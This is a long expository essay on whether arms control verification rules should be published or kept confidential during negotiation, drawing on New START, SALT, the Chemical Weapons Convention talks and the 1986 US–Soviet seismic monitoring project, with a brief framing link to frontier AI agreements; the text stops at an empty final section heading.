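# Publishing or Withholding Verification Rules in Arms Control and Frontier AI Agreements

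## What verification rules are and who may see them

Arms control agreements limit the weapons that states may build, deploy or test. The more ambitious ones also set out how each side will verify that the other is keeping its word. The Institute for Defense Analyses (1963), a research centre that advises the US government, defined verification as "the totality of means, of which inspection is just one" by which a state can determine whether another is complying. A verification rule is any agreed provision on how this checking works, such as a definition, a way of counting, a right to inspect or a list of data to hand over.

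Governments have argued for a century over how much of this outsiders should see. Many diplomats want the talks closed until the parties have a finished text. Some critics of closed diplomacy want the proposed rules published while the parties are still negotiating them. A third option is to publish the rules but withhold working details, such as which base the inspectors will visit next. Governments and companies writing limits for frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, now face the same choice. Their inspectors may need to check the computing used in training or a score on a safety test. The longest record of such choices comes from nuclear arms control.

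### Checking a limit on missiles

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. It set three ceilings for each side: 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, whether deployed or not. To verify compliance with such limits, each side has to learn what the other owns, agree on what counts as a missile, and find a way to check what the other has told it.

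Verification begins with a declaration in which each party states the number and types of its weapons and the bases where it keeps them. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US State Department prepared for the Senate, the two sides were to exchange site diagrams within 45 days of signing the treaty and full data within 45 days of its entry into force.

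Counting rules turn the declared objects into totals. Without them, two honest governments could look at the same base and reach different totals. If a state stores its missiles in separate stages, the first stage counts as the missile. A launch canister counts as holding a missile once it leaves the plant that loaded it, so nobody has to open it. When a crew lifts a missile out of its silo for maintenance, the missile no longer counts as "deployed", and its owner has five days to report the change.

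Warheads are harder to count than missiles because several can sit under one nose cone, and three successive treaties handled them differently. START I, signed in 1991, assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so a missile assigned eight counted as eight even when it carried four. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no common rule, and each government decided by its own method which of its warheads were deployed. New START counted the reentry vehicles (the cones that bring warheads down through the atmosphere) actually on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead, however many weapons the bomber could carry. The State Department reasoned that an actual count for bombers would have come to zero, because neither country keeps nuclear weapons loaded on them from day to day, and that bombers are too slow to be useful for a surprise first strike.

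A rule of this kind can change what a headline figure means. The Moscow Treaty had allowed each side between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, so supporters of New START could describe its limit of 1,550 as a cut of nearly a third from the top of that range. The New Paradigms Forum replied in *The "New START" Agreement* that a country already near the bottom of the range would have to remove only 150 warheads, less than nine per cent, and that the bomber rule made it uncertain whether the treaty would force any reduction. The Forum could make this argument because the counting rule was public, but it couldn't settle the question while the actual warhead numbers were classified.

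States check each other's declarations from outside the other's territory with their own satellites, radars and other sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Under Article X of New START, each party promised not to interfere with the other's systems or use concealment that would impede them, although it could still put ordinary covers and weather shelters over missiles at its bases. Some required notices were meant to aid satellite monitoring. For example, a party had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile left its factory, so the other side knew where and when to look.

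Satellites cannot see under a nose cone, so the treaty provided for inspectors. One type of visit covered bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, where inspectors compared the declared numbers with what they found. If the host said that an object on a missile was not nuclear, inspectors could check with radiation detectors. Another type covered storage sites, repair plants and other places holding weapons that were not deployed, along with facilities that a party said it had closed. An overview in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) noted two limits on any such visit: the host is a sovereign state that must agree to every element of it, and the result is a snapshot of one place at one time. Allan Krass, in SIPRI's *Verification* (1985), was more sceptical and thought many in the West overrated on-site inspection. Krass was writing before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles brought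 routine American and Soviet inspections. Later practice showed that the superpowers would accept inspectors, which answers the political part of Krass's doubt but does not solve the snapshot problem.

Data exchange keeps the original declaration current. Under New START, the parties maintained a shared database and notified each other of changes through dedicated communication centres in each country. They also agreed to share telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight, for an equal number of launches on each side, up to five a year.

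Someone then has to decide what the evidence shows. Krass observed that assessing evidence is far more subjective than collecting it and cannot be separated from the politics of the moment. New START left much to such judgement. If one party fielded a new long-range weapon and said that the treaty did not cover it, the other could take the matter to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The deploying party then had to try to resolve the question, but it did not have to delay deployment in the meantime.

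### Which part, from whom and when

Calling an agreement of this sort "public" or "secret" conflates which layer of it is withheld, from whom, and for how long.

A single treaty can treat the layers differently. New START's limits and counting rules were in the published text, so the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* could set them out. The text did not disclose the monitoring methods. It used the phrase "national technical means," which protects satellites without describing them. The SALT I agreements of 1972 had used the phrase in the same way, six years before President Carter publicly acknowledged that the United States had photographic reconnaissance satellites. New START also had different rules for different kinds of data. Either side could publish the overall totals and anything about its own forces. Both had to agree before either could publish what it had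 learned about the other's forces, or geographic coordinates, site diagrams and the identifying numbers of individual weapons.

A treaty partner has to know a rule to follow it, so what a state keeps from its partner is usually a capability or a plan, such as how much its satellites can make out. A legislature that must approve a treaty needs the text before it votes, but the American and Russian governments applied several of New START's provisions provisionally from signature, while ratification was still pending. These included the protection of satellites and the restrictions on releasing data. The public sees the rules later, and third states generally see what the public sees, unless a party briefs them in private. This matters for any wider agreement. China, for example, was never a party to New START, but its officials can read the treaty's counting rules as easily as anyone else.

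The clearest treatment of timing is an annex to START I, which the parties' joint commission adopted in May 1994 and which survives as the U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Information Contained in Notifications* (2002). Two dozen kinds of treaty notice were never to become public, including notices of missile flight tests and of the accidental loss of a weapon. Most of the others, such as notices of upcoming inspections, became releasable three months after the activity ended. A further group, which covered movements of mobile missiles and bomber exercises, also became releasable after three months, but the country that had supplied the information could object and keep it closed indefinitely. Coordinates and inspectors' passport numbers stayed secret in every notice. The annex itself is public, so outsiders could know what the two governments were withholding and when some of it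 would be released.

The table gives examples from several agreements. A dash means only that the table has no example for that cell.

| Layer | The other party | The legislature | The public and third states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Open during talks: New START's ceiling on launchers, which the two sides added as they negotiated | – | Open at signature: New START's ceilings of 700, 1,550 and 800 |
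| Counting rule | – | Open before ratification: the State Department's explanation of the bomber rule | – |
| Monitoring method | Withheld in operation: how much detail each side's satellites can make out | Withheld at adoption: the 2015 arrangement between Iran and the UN's nuclear inspectors for the Parchin military site | Withheld until 1978: American use of photographic satellites |
| Choice of sites | Withheld until the team arrives in the country: which base New START inspectors will visit | – | Withheld until three months after the visit: START I inspection notices |
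| Data | Withheld in operation: telemetry from missile tests beyond the agreed five a year | – | Withheld unless both sides agree: New START site diagrams |
| Compliance question | – | – | Withheld permanently: requests for a special session of START I's commission |

A treaty body can keep its discussions confidential and still publish the agreements it reaches. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission met in private, and its work was confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise, but its written agreements were public by default. Anyone can read its *Agreement Number 2* (2012), on how much telemetry each side would supply for a launch, but the confidentiality rule covers the delegations' discussions in Geneva before they signed it.

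### Open covenants and registered treaties

The case against secrecy usually starts with the first of President Woodrow Wilson's Fourteen Points, which in January 1918 called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". Secret treaties among the European powers had helped to discredit the old diplomacy, and the Bolsheviks had just published several from the Russian archives. Taken literally, the phrase requires both the agreement and the negotiations to be open. Wilson narrowed this demand within months, explaining that he had meant to rule out only secret agreements, not private discussion of delicate matters. He then negotiated much of the Versailles settlement in private.

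International law adopted the narrower reading. Under the Covenant of the League of Nations, a treaty did not bind members until they had registered it. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter replaced that provision with a milder one in 1945. Members must register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and the Secretariat publishes them. An unregistered agreement still binds, but a party that fails to register it cannot invoke it before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

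The duty to publish under Article 102 of the UN Charter applies only to finished agreements, so a government can comply while keeping every draft, proposal and cable secret. The article also does not cover data that parties exchange once a treaty is in operation, or political understandings that they do not intend as law. The status of a separate document on inspection procedures can be disputed, as happened in Washington with the Parchin arrangement. The Charter therefore supports publishing a verification rule once states have adopted it in a treaty, but it does not address whether anyone should see the rule earlier.

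### Nuclear talks in 2026

There are currently no negotiations over the largest arsenals that could be opened or closed to outsiders. New START expired on 5 February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that favours such treaties, put much of the blame on President Trump. In the group's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he wrote that Trump let the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor and turned down President Putin's offer to keep respecting its central limits in the meantime. The US administration wanted a new arrangement that would include China. China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

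Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and issued a short four-point declaration (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). In the last point, they reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Kimball pointed out that the three countries, with Britain and France, have already had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, and that it has produced no tangible results on arms control.

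The declaration is entirely public, and it contains no limit that anyone could verify. Kimball's proposal would need verification rules almost at once. Under it, the five powers would freeze the size of their nuclear forces and pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles and bombers. Satellites could largely verify the number of silos, submarines and bombers. A promise about the warheads on each missile would be far harder to check without inspectors, and the treaty that gave American and Russian inspectors the right to check is no longer in force.

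## The case for confidential negotiation

Negotiators argue for secrecy during the months or years before signature, while the rules are still drafts. They share their proposals with the other party but want to keep them from the press, most legislators and third states. They worry about how publication would affect tentative offers, packages of concessions, intelligence and opening positions.

### Offers, packages and sensors

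Negotiators often have to make an offer before they know whether it could lead to an agreement. A government can easily drop such an offer only if nobody outside the talks has seen it. If both claims are true, publishing each proposal immediately will discourage tentative offers, and each side will lose a way of finding out what the other would accept.

Offers can move a long way during negotiations, as they did on New START's launcher limit. *Some details of the New START* (2011) describes negotiating papers that the newspaper Le Temps later posted online. The United States first proposed a limit of 1,100 launchers. By November 2009 it was ready to accept 800, while Russia suggested 500, and the two presidents apparently had to step in to bring the number to 700. If the United States had published its first figure, critics could have called every later move a retreat from 1,100.

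Secrecy helps governments explore concessions, but it also makes it easier to withdraw one that the other side was counting on. Linton Brooks, the last chief US negotiator of START I, described his experience in a review of the book *Negotiating the New START Treaty* (Brooks 2021). He recalled trying to settle issues with his counterpart in private, often over lunch, and Moscow's negotiators repudiating positions they had already accepted.

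Package deals need privacy for a different reason. Most agreements trade a loss on one item for a gain on another, and the people who lose on an item usually care about it more than anyone else. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Robert Putnam (1988) described the Law of the Sea talks, where the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. If each group could set the national position on its own issue, he argued, other countries would almost certainly find the resulting package unacceptable. In an arms treaty, a government might accept fewer inspections in return for more data from missile tests. If it publishes the inspection clause in March and the data clause in June, opponents have three months to attack the loss before anyone can see the gain. Negotiators conclude that they should release a package only as a whole. This reason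 justifies secrecy only until the package is complete.

Draft rules can also reveal what a state's monitoring can detect. A government has most reason to demand inspections where its satellites and other sensors fall short, so an outsider who read successive drafts could guess where the gaps are from the demands it kept and the ones it dropped. Confidential talks hide this from third states but not from the other party, which reads the same proposals, so a state still has to be careful about what it asks for to protect its sources and methods.

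### Two-level games and an inspection quota

When a leader announces an opening position in public, people at home may treat it as a promise, and the leader loses support by retreating from it. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. If the leaders on both sides face such costs, their public positions can rule out a deal that each would have accepted in private.

Putnam described negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator has to reach a deal with foreign counterparts and also win approval for it at home, whether from a legislature, government departments, interest groups or public opinion. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval the "win-set". The two sides can make a deal only where their win-sets overlap. Publicity tends to shrink the win-sets because it draws in groups that worry less about the talks failing. Putnam gave this as one reason most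 professional diplomats value secrecy.

Suppose states A and B are negotiating how many visits a year each may make to the other's missile bases. A wants many visits and B wants few. A's legislature would approve any quota of six or more, and B's military would tolerate up to nine, so any quota from six to nine would satisfy both. In private, the negotiators can start far apart and work towards seven or eight.

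Now suppose A's president announces that A needs at least ten visits, and B's president announces that B will accept at most four. Each can retreat by two visits before the audience cost becomes too high for the treaty to win approval. A can no longer accept fewer than eight, or B more than six, so no quota will satisfy both.

| Who announces a figure | Fewest visits A can accept | Most visits B can accept | Quotas acceptable to both |
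|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 9 | 6, 7, 8 or 9 |
| Only A (at least 10) | 8 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| Only B (at most 4) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 8 | 6 | None |

Each president is tempted to announce a figure because announcing one helps that president if the other stays quiet. If only A announces a figure, the only quotas left are the two A likes best. Putnam made the same point with a diagram in which one side gains by shrinking its win-set a little but causes deadlock by shrinking it further. A confidentiality rule that binds both delegations removes the temptation.

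The result depends on the size of the audience cost. If each president could retreat by three visits instead of two, they could still agree on seven. Real talks have failed over such numbers. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that Washington and Moscow could not agree on how many on-site inspections a comprehensive nuclear test ban should allow. This does not by itself show that publicity caused the failure.

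Putnam's theory suggests that arms control is especially exposed to this problem. He argued that in talks such as SALT, a negotiator is unlikely to be criticized at home for cutting the other side's weapons too deeply. People disagree mainly about how much risk of deadlock to accept to get more, so most of the pressure comes from hawks. Inspection rules are a partial exception because they usually apply to both sides. A government that publicly demands ten visits abroad is usually also offering to host ten at home, and the officers who run the bases may object.

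In the basic version of Putnam's theory, the negotiator has no policy preferences and only wants a deal that people at home will approve. This assumption matters a great deal for secrecy, because people at home have more reason to watch a negotiator whose aims may differ from theirs. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archival research on those talks to challenge Putnam's account.

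### Why a watched negotiator takes a harder line

The political scientist David Stasavage built a game-theoretic model around that possibility. *Open-door or closed-door* (Stasavage 2004) compares talks that constituents can watch with talks where they see only the result.

In the model, a representative bargains on behalf of constituents. Some representatives want what their constituents want, while others lean towards the other side, and the constituents cannot tell which kind they have. The representative also knows more than her constituents do about how much the other side will concede. She cares about both the deal and her reputation for loyalty.

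When negotiations are private, constituents see the final agreement but do not know which side proposed its terms. A moderate agreement therefore hurts the representative's reputation little. If she is loyal and learns that the other side will concede no more, she can offer a compromise.

When negotiations are public, constituents see their representative's offer but not what she knows about the other side, so a moderate offer looks like one a disloyal representative would make. She can prove her loyalty by demanding more, even when she expects the other side to refuse. Stasavage called this posturing, and it makes a breakdown more likely.

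In a hypothetical negotiation, a tough treaty is worth 10 points to the constituents, a moderate one 6, and no treaty 0. The representative privately learns that a tough demand has a 40 per cent chance of success and will otherwise end the talks, while the other side would certainly accept a moderate offer. The tough demand is worth 4 points on average, so a loyal representative negotiating in private makes the moderate offer. In public she may make the tough demand anyway, leaving her constituents 2 points worse off on average.

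The same reasoning can favour openness. If the tough demand had a 90 per cent chance of success, it would be worth nine on average. A disloyal representative could still settle for six in private, and nobody at home would know that more was available. If her constituents were watching, she would have to make the tough demand to look loyal. Openness is better when constituents have good reason to doubt their representative and would lose little from a breakdown. If they mostly trust her and need her judgement of what the other side will accept, private talks are better.

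The result can also arise when agents are loyal. In Fingleton and Raith's model in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, constituents doubt their agent's skill at reading the opponent, and less skilled agents bargain more aggressively when someone is watching. A harder line can sometimes be the right choice. In the model in *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, open talks let constituents end the negotiation after the parties have rejected an offer. That threat makes the other side less likely to refuse, so the constituents' agent can ask for more.

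### What former negotiators report

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator of New START, saw her Russian counterpart, Anatoly Antonov, come under this kind of pressure. In a 2021 talk at Chatham House, a London research institute, she described an article in a Russian military newspaper that said the Russian side would never get the better of her. She thought its real target was Antonov, who then had to prove his toughness to his own side. Among other things, he shut her out of important meetings in the Kremlin.

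Gottemoeller also said that the lack of press attention was "very helpful", because her team could fight its battles inside the government without also having to answer public scepticism. But she was glad that the press had missed her eight-month deadline, not a draft verification rule, so her evidence supports quiet negotiation more directly than it supports secret texts.

Even in closed talks, she faced pressure to posture from her own delegation. The men on her team told her to show some anger, so one day she shouted at the Russians for repeatedly raising missile defence, and her colleagues were jubilant. She did it once more in November 2009, when the Russians withdrew some important compromises.

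Mayhew and colleagues, writing for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, drew on former negotiators and a workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers. They advised governments to raise compliance concerns early and, where possible, in confidence, because public disputes "can harden into fixed policy positions". They took this lesson from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violating it. Their advice is about treaties already in operation. Audience costs could also harden positions on a draft, but Mayhew and colleagues did not test this.

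The study's discussion of "constructive ambiguity" is more relevant to drafting. The term means wording vague enough for both sides to accept while interpreting it differently. The study calls the technique risky but sometimes very effective on side issues. It would be harder to use in public, where journalists and legislators could ask each government what the words meant. For verification rules, that may be an argument for publicity, since two readings of a counting rule can later lead to an accusation of cheating.

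Gottemoeller and Brooks can say from direct experience that privacy helped them. But both completed their treaties in closed talks, so they cannot know how the same talks would have gone in the open.

### Ratification as a later check

Confidentiality can also protect bad deals. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, describes an experiment in which participants who had to compete used private channels to seek favours from those in power and make backroom deals. When all communication had to be public, participants competed less and reached more equal outcomes. A laboratory game differs greatly from treaty negotiations, but one of Putnam's own examples supports the same point. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages in the 1980s, but their talks collapsed as soon as they became public, which few people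 would consider a loss.

Negotiators reply that scrutiny comes later, when the legislature receives a finished text. The Senate had this argument over New START in 2010. The Moscow Times reported in *US Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START* that Gottemoeller told senators there had been no backroom deals, while Senator Jim DeMint kept pressing for the transcript of the talks. Kingston Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, argued that senators already had what they needed after 21 hearings, answers to more than 900 questions and a summary of the record on missile defence. He also cited a Senate committee's 1988 warning that routine access to negotiating records would make negotiators less candid and encourage posturing. On this view, even disclosure after signature can affect later talks.

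Ratification lets legislators reject a bad agreement but gives them little power to improve one. As Putnam pointed out, any change to the text counts as a rejection unless the other parties accept it. A senator who thinks a counting rule is too loose has to choose between that rule and no treaty. Conditions attached to approval can also block a treaty. Brooks described how the Senate approved START II in 1996 but stated that its approval did not oblige the United States to accept changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. Russia's legislature then set its own condition, that the United States ratify a later set of ABM agreements, and START II never took effect.

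US trade law offers a partial remedy. A 1974 act guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on finished trade deals and set up private-sector committees to improve communication between interest groups and negotiators. A similar arrangement for arms control could let selected legislators and experts comment on unpublished drafts of inspection rules.

A finished text also does not show what else the negotiators could have obtained. In the example above, the constituents would see a treaty worth six but could not know that the representative had passed up a good chance of getting one worth ten.

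The negotiating record can also matter long after ratification. In the 1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the record of the ABM Treaty talks supported a looser reading, which would have allowed advanced development and testing of new missile defences. According to Reif, Senators Sam Nunn and Carl Levin obtained the record and used it to show that the claim was unfounded. Since then, the Senate has approved treaties on the condition that they be interpreted according to their text and what the executive told senators before the vote. This reduces the need to see the record, but senators have to rely on the executive's account.

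A promise of later scrutiny means least where the legislature has no real vote. Brooks noted that ratification is a formality in some countries. Even in the United States, Congress may not get to examine a side arrangement before it is adopted, as happened with the one for Parchin.

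## The case for publishing the rules during negotiation

Supporters of openness want governments to publish proposed rules while negotiators can still change them, because legislators can do little to improve a finished treaty. They argue that people should be able to contest a rule that will bind or protect them, that outside experts will catch mistakes, and that legislators who have followed the talks are less likely to reject the result. They also suspect that officials who dislike a limit can use secrecy to claim that nobody could verify it.

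### A say for the people affected

An inspection rule can determine who may enter a private factory, and a counting rule can determine how many warheads a neighbouring country keeps. The democratic argument is that the factory owner and the neighbours should have a say before the rule is final. Alvira (2023), in *Nuclear Secrecy*, argued that governments should involve the public in decisions about nuclear programmes, and that people living near a nuclear site can take part without knowing its security procedures in detail. Alvira was writing about civil nuclear programmes, which a government can change after consulting its own citizens, whereas a treaty draft also needs another state's consent. Even so, a citizen can judge whether inspectors should have access to private factories without knowing which factory they will visit first.

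The argument is strongest when a treaty binds people who take no part in negotiating it. Missile treaties mainly bind governments, which negotiate for themselves. A ban on chemical weapons also affects companies, because many ingredients of poison gas have commercial uses and inspectors have to visit the plants that make them.

A right to comment may mean little in practice for the wider public. The UN's disarmament research institute commissioned a guide to the chemical weapons talks partly because such negotiations received little media coverage. The guide, *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), takes more than 300 pages to explain the draft and its background. Most people who comment on such a draft will be specialists or have a direct interest in it.

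### SALT and the prestige of secrecy

A small part of the US executive branch controlled American policy on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, which began in 1969. By the late 1970s, critics were complaining that both supporters and sceptics of arms control had come to treat secrecy as proof that the talks were serious. The critics thought this had done real damage, because academics and journalists wrote little about specific ways to limit weapons, so Congress and the public had few independent proposals to compare with the government's.

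Secrecy also excluded people inside the government. In January 1978 the Federation of American Scientists, a group that campaigned for arms control, reported that SALT secrecy had divided the staff of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency into those involved and those generally left out.

Conservatives who distrusted the talks also objected to the secrecy. In July 1971 the reporter William Beecher described the American negotiating position on the front page of The New York Times, and the White House tapped his telephone. Schlafly argued in *SALT secrecy and advisers* that Beecher had given away no weapon designs and had only told Americans what their diplomats were offering. This defence works best for offers already made, because printing a fallback position shows the other side how hard it can push.

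President Nixon credited the early progress in the SALT talks to an agreed policy of privacy. According to *The Course of SALT Negotiations*, the two sides first discussed general ideas about strategic stability, to avoid an early deadlock over opening positions. Avoiding deadlock is a good reason for privacy in the first months of a negotiation, but a weaker reason for keeping the public uninformed for seven years.

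SALT also gives some evidence on whether a better-informed legislature is more likely to approve a treaty. In November 1977 the Secretary of State and the chief arms control official twice briefed senators in secret on the talks for a second agreement, SALT II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's edited transcript, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), came out about a year before the treaty was signed. The Senate never ratified the treaty, as Platt noted in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*. SALT II shows that keeping senators informed is not enough to get a treaty ratified, but it does not show that the briefings failed, because President Carter had asked the Senate to postpone the vote after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

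### Chemical weapons: a public draft and practice inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the best example of verification rules that outsiders could read while negotiators were still writing them. About forty states negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. In 1984 they agreed on the structure of a joint draft, called the "rolling text" because they kept revising it. New versions appeared as numbered conference documents. Bernauer reprinted the main body of the August 1989 version, its list of chemicals and its protocol on inspection procedures, and explained which parts of the draft were agreed, disputed or missing.

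Some of the gaps were practical. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) found that the resources an international inspectorate would need were hard to estimate without trial inspections at existing sites. Governments soon began to hold them. Lewis (1989), in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*, reported that the chairman of the talks told a news conference that the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had carried out mock inspections.

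Many governments then shared their results. The papers of the Conference on Disarmament include trial inspection reports from Egypt and France. A 1991 list from the conference adds one from New Zealand and a joint report on two practice "challenge inspections", the kind a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating. At a meeting of the Conference on Disarmament (1988), a Finnish delegate presented the thirteenth in a series of research reports on how to take and analyse chemical samples.

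Ross, Sams and Wright (1991), in *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons*, used more than forty of these trials, at both military and civilian sites, to estimate the new inspectorate's staff and initial cost. They also compared the draft's system for inspecting industry with a Swedish alternative and found that the choice would make little difference to the cost. This was useful to know while both were still under discussion. Under a separate agreement with Washington, Soviet delegations visited working commercial plants owned by DuPont in New Jersey and AKZO in West Virginia.

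The trials were also relevant to protecting trade secrets, since a company that admits inspectors risks revealing how it makes its products. A 1991 study by the Italian foreign policy institute IAI used the trials to examine the draft's annex on confidential information, and concluded that they offered a great deal of material for improving the convention. The finished treaty has such an annex, and also lets a state cover sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection if it makes every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

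Challenge inspections changed a good deal during the talks. Cooper (1990), in *Inspections on Request*, recalled that negotiators had first thought of them as dramatic measures of last resort, and explained why agreeing on their scope was so hard. Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, was writing in a public quarterly, so outside experts could read about the problem from someone trying to solve it.

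Outsiders had much less influence on the basic design. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, a US–Soviet working group had begun discussing the main ideas years earlier, including controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons, a permanent secretariat, and both routine and challenge inspections. The two governments had developed these ideas in private, though companies and laboratories could help make them workable.

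The trials also had limits, since governments organised them and decided what to report, and the hosts were cooperating. Such a trial can reveal that a procedure is too slow or exposes a company's secrets, but it is weaker evidence of whether inspectors would catch a host that was hiding something. The convention had 193 parties by December 2025, and SIPRI reports that they had destroyed all declared stockpiles by 2023, although serious disputes remain over compliance by Syria and Russia. This success cannot all be credited to the open draft, because Soviet policy changed profoundly during the same years and the convention might have succeeded with a secret draft.

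### Seismometers near a Soviet test site

The chemical talks had a draft that outsiders could improve, but the United States and the Soviet Union were not negotiating a ban on nuclear tests when American scientists set out in 1986 to show that one could be verified. The 1963 test ban treaty had left out underground tests, in part because of a dispute over how many inspections to allow. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that nobody could verify the halt.

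That October the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov surprised the American physicist Frank von Hippel by telling him that Moscow would let a foreign group place seismometers, which record ground vibrations, around its main test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (Cochran 2025). Von Hippel found people who were interested, and Velikhov responded, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" (von Hippel and Kurokawa 2021, *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3*). One of the interested people was Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. On 28 May 1986 the Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations near each country's main test site.

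Cochran (1987) reports in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* that the Council raised about $1 million in three weeks, and the scientists opened the first station on 9 July. By the end of August they had three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site. They first installed instruments on the surface, then others in boreholes up to 100 metres deep, where there was less background noise. These could pick up high-frequency vibrations, which help distinguish an explosion from an earthquake.

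In *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (Cochran 2026), the physicist recalled arriving in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and learning that his team could not go on to the test site area. Soviet officials relented after Cochran agreed in writing that the project did not need to record weapons tests. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before every explosion, and the team had to shut down and seal the instruments. Over the next two months, the stations were off about half the time.

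Cochran argued that the shutdowns did little harm, because the project was meant to show how to detect secret tests, and each shutdown gave the Council advance notice of an official one. That is reasonable for a demonstration, but a treaty could not rely on stations that the inspected country could switch off at will.

The project did show that the Soviet Union would accept foreign monitors close to its test site. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine said that American officials had kept demanding such access because they were sure Moscow would refuse. In August 1986 Paine, then a congressional aide, put up a display about the monitoring stations outside the House chamber. Members walked past it on their way to vote on a measure to stop US tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The measure passed, which surprised even campaigners for a test ban, though nobody can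 say how many members voted for it because of the stations.

The scientists did not change the Reagan administration's policy. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) notes that a testing moratorium took another six years to pass the Senate. The 1996 test ban treaty has still not entered into force.

Three stations around one known site also could not show that a complete ban was verifiable. Cochran cited research suggesting that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a one-kiloton limit even if the tester muffled the explosion in a large cavern. Other experts thought the lowest reliable limit might be as high as ten kilotons. Some explosions would be too small for even the best network to identify with confidence.

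Most of these accounts come from people who took part in the project and wanted a test ban. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) said the project's purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a ban, which should have been a conclusion drawn from the experiment. The accounts also conflict about how much official backing the participants had. Cochran said in 1987 that Velikhov had obtained the Soviet government's approval before signing the agreement, but in 2026 he said that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed.

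### When officials say that a limit cannot be verified

Governments usually know more than outsiders about what their sensors can detect, so officials who oppose a limit for other reasons may be able to dismiss it as unverifiable. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argued that American officials had dismissed a test ban this way. The institutions that judged whether the United States could verify limits on testing opposed further limits.

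Some of their evidence concerns data that the government chose not to collect or release. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting twelve American seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In 1988 the administration told a House committee that such stations would serve "no practical purpose", and again complained of inadequate data. It also refused to release figures on past Soviet tests that Moscow was reportedly willing to publish, during a long dispute over whether some of those tests had been illegally large.

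The administration preferred a method that measured an explosion with a cable in a nearby hole. The crew had to drill the hole in advance, so the method could not detect a secret test. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior arms control post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that officials who wanted to slow progress towards a ban saw such limitations as advantages. His testimony matters because he opposed a ban himself. Van der Vink and Paine, by contrast, worked for organisations that had set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union.

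This is good evidence that secrecy can protect a misleading claim about verification, but weaker evidence for publishing draft treaties. Officials made many of these claims in open congressional hearings, and critics needed measurements to answer them. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey agreed with the Soviet Academy to build a larger network, which would supply some of the missing data without changing how governments negotiated.

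### Lobbying and posturing

Negotiators reply that the people most eager to read a draft often have the most to lose from it. A chemical company may object to an inspection because it puts trade secrets at real risk, or may use the same argument just to weaken the inspection. Diplomats may struggle to tell the difference, because the company knows its plant better than they do. They could ask companies to publish their objections so that independent chemists can check them, but a company may be unwilling to explain in public what it needs to hide.

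Publicity also encourages posturing, and both superpowers used the seismic project for it. Cochran said Velikhov used the project to promote glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness. The US government limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days in the country and barred them from the proposed Nevada station sites unless they first watched a demonstration of the American cable method. Cochran complained that the administration was using the scientists for propaganda.

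The chemical talks avoided some of this by keeping the bargaining private. Delegates spoke in public sessions and released new drafts, but they negotiated the wording in closed committee meetings and informal consultations. A company could therefore study a proposed inspection clause and object to it without learning what one delegation had offered another for it.

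## The case for publishing the rules and withholding inspection details

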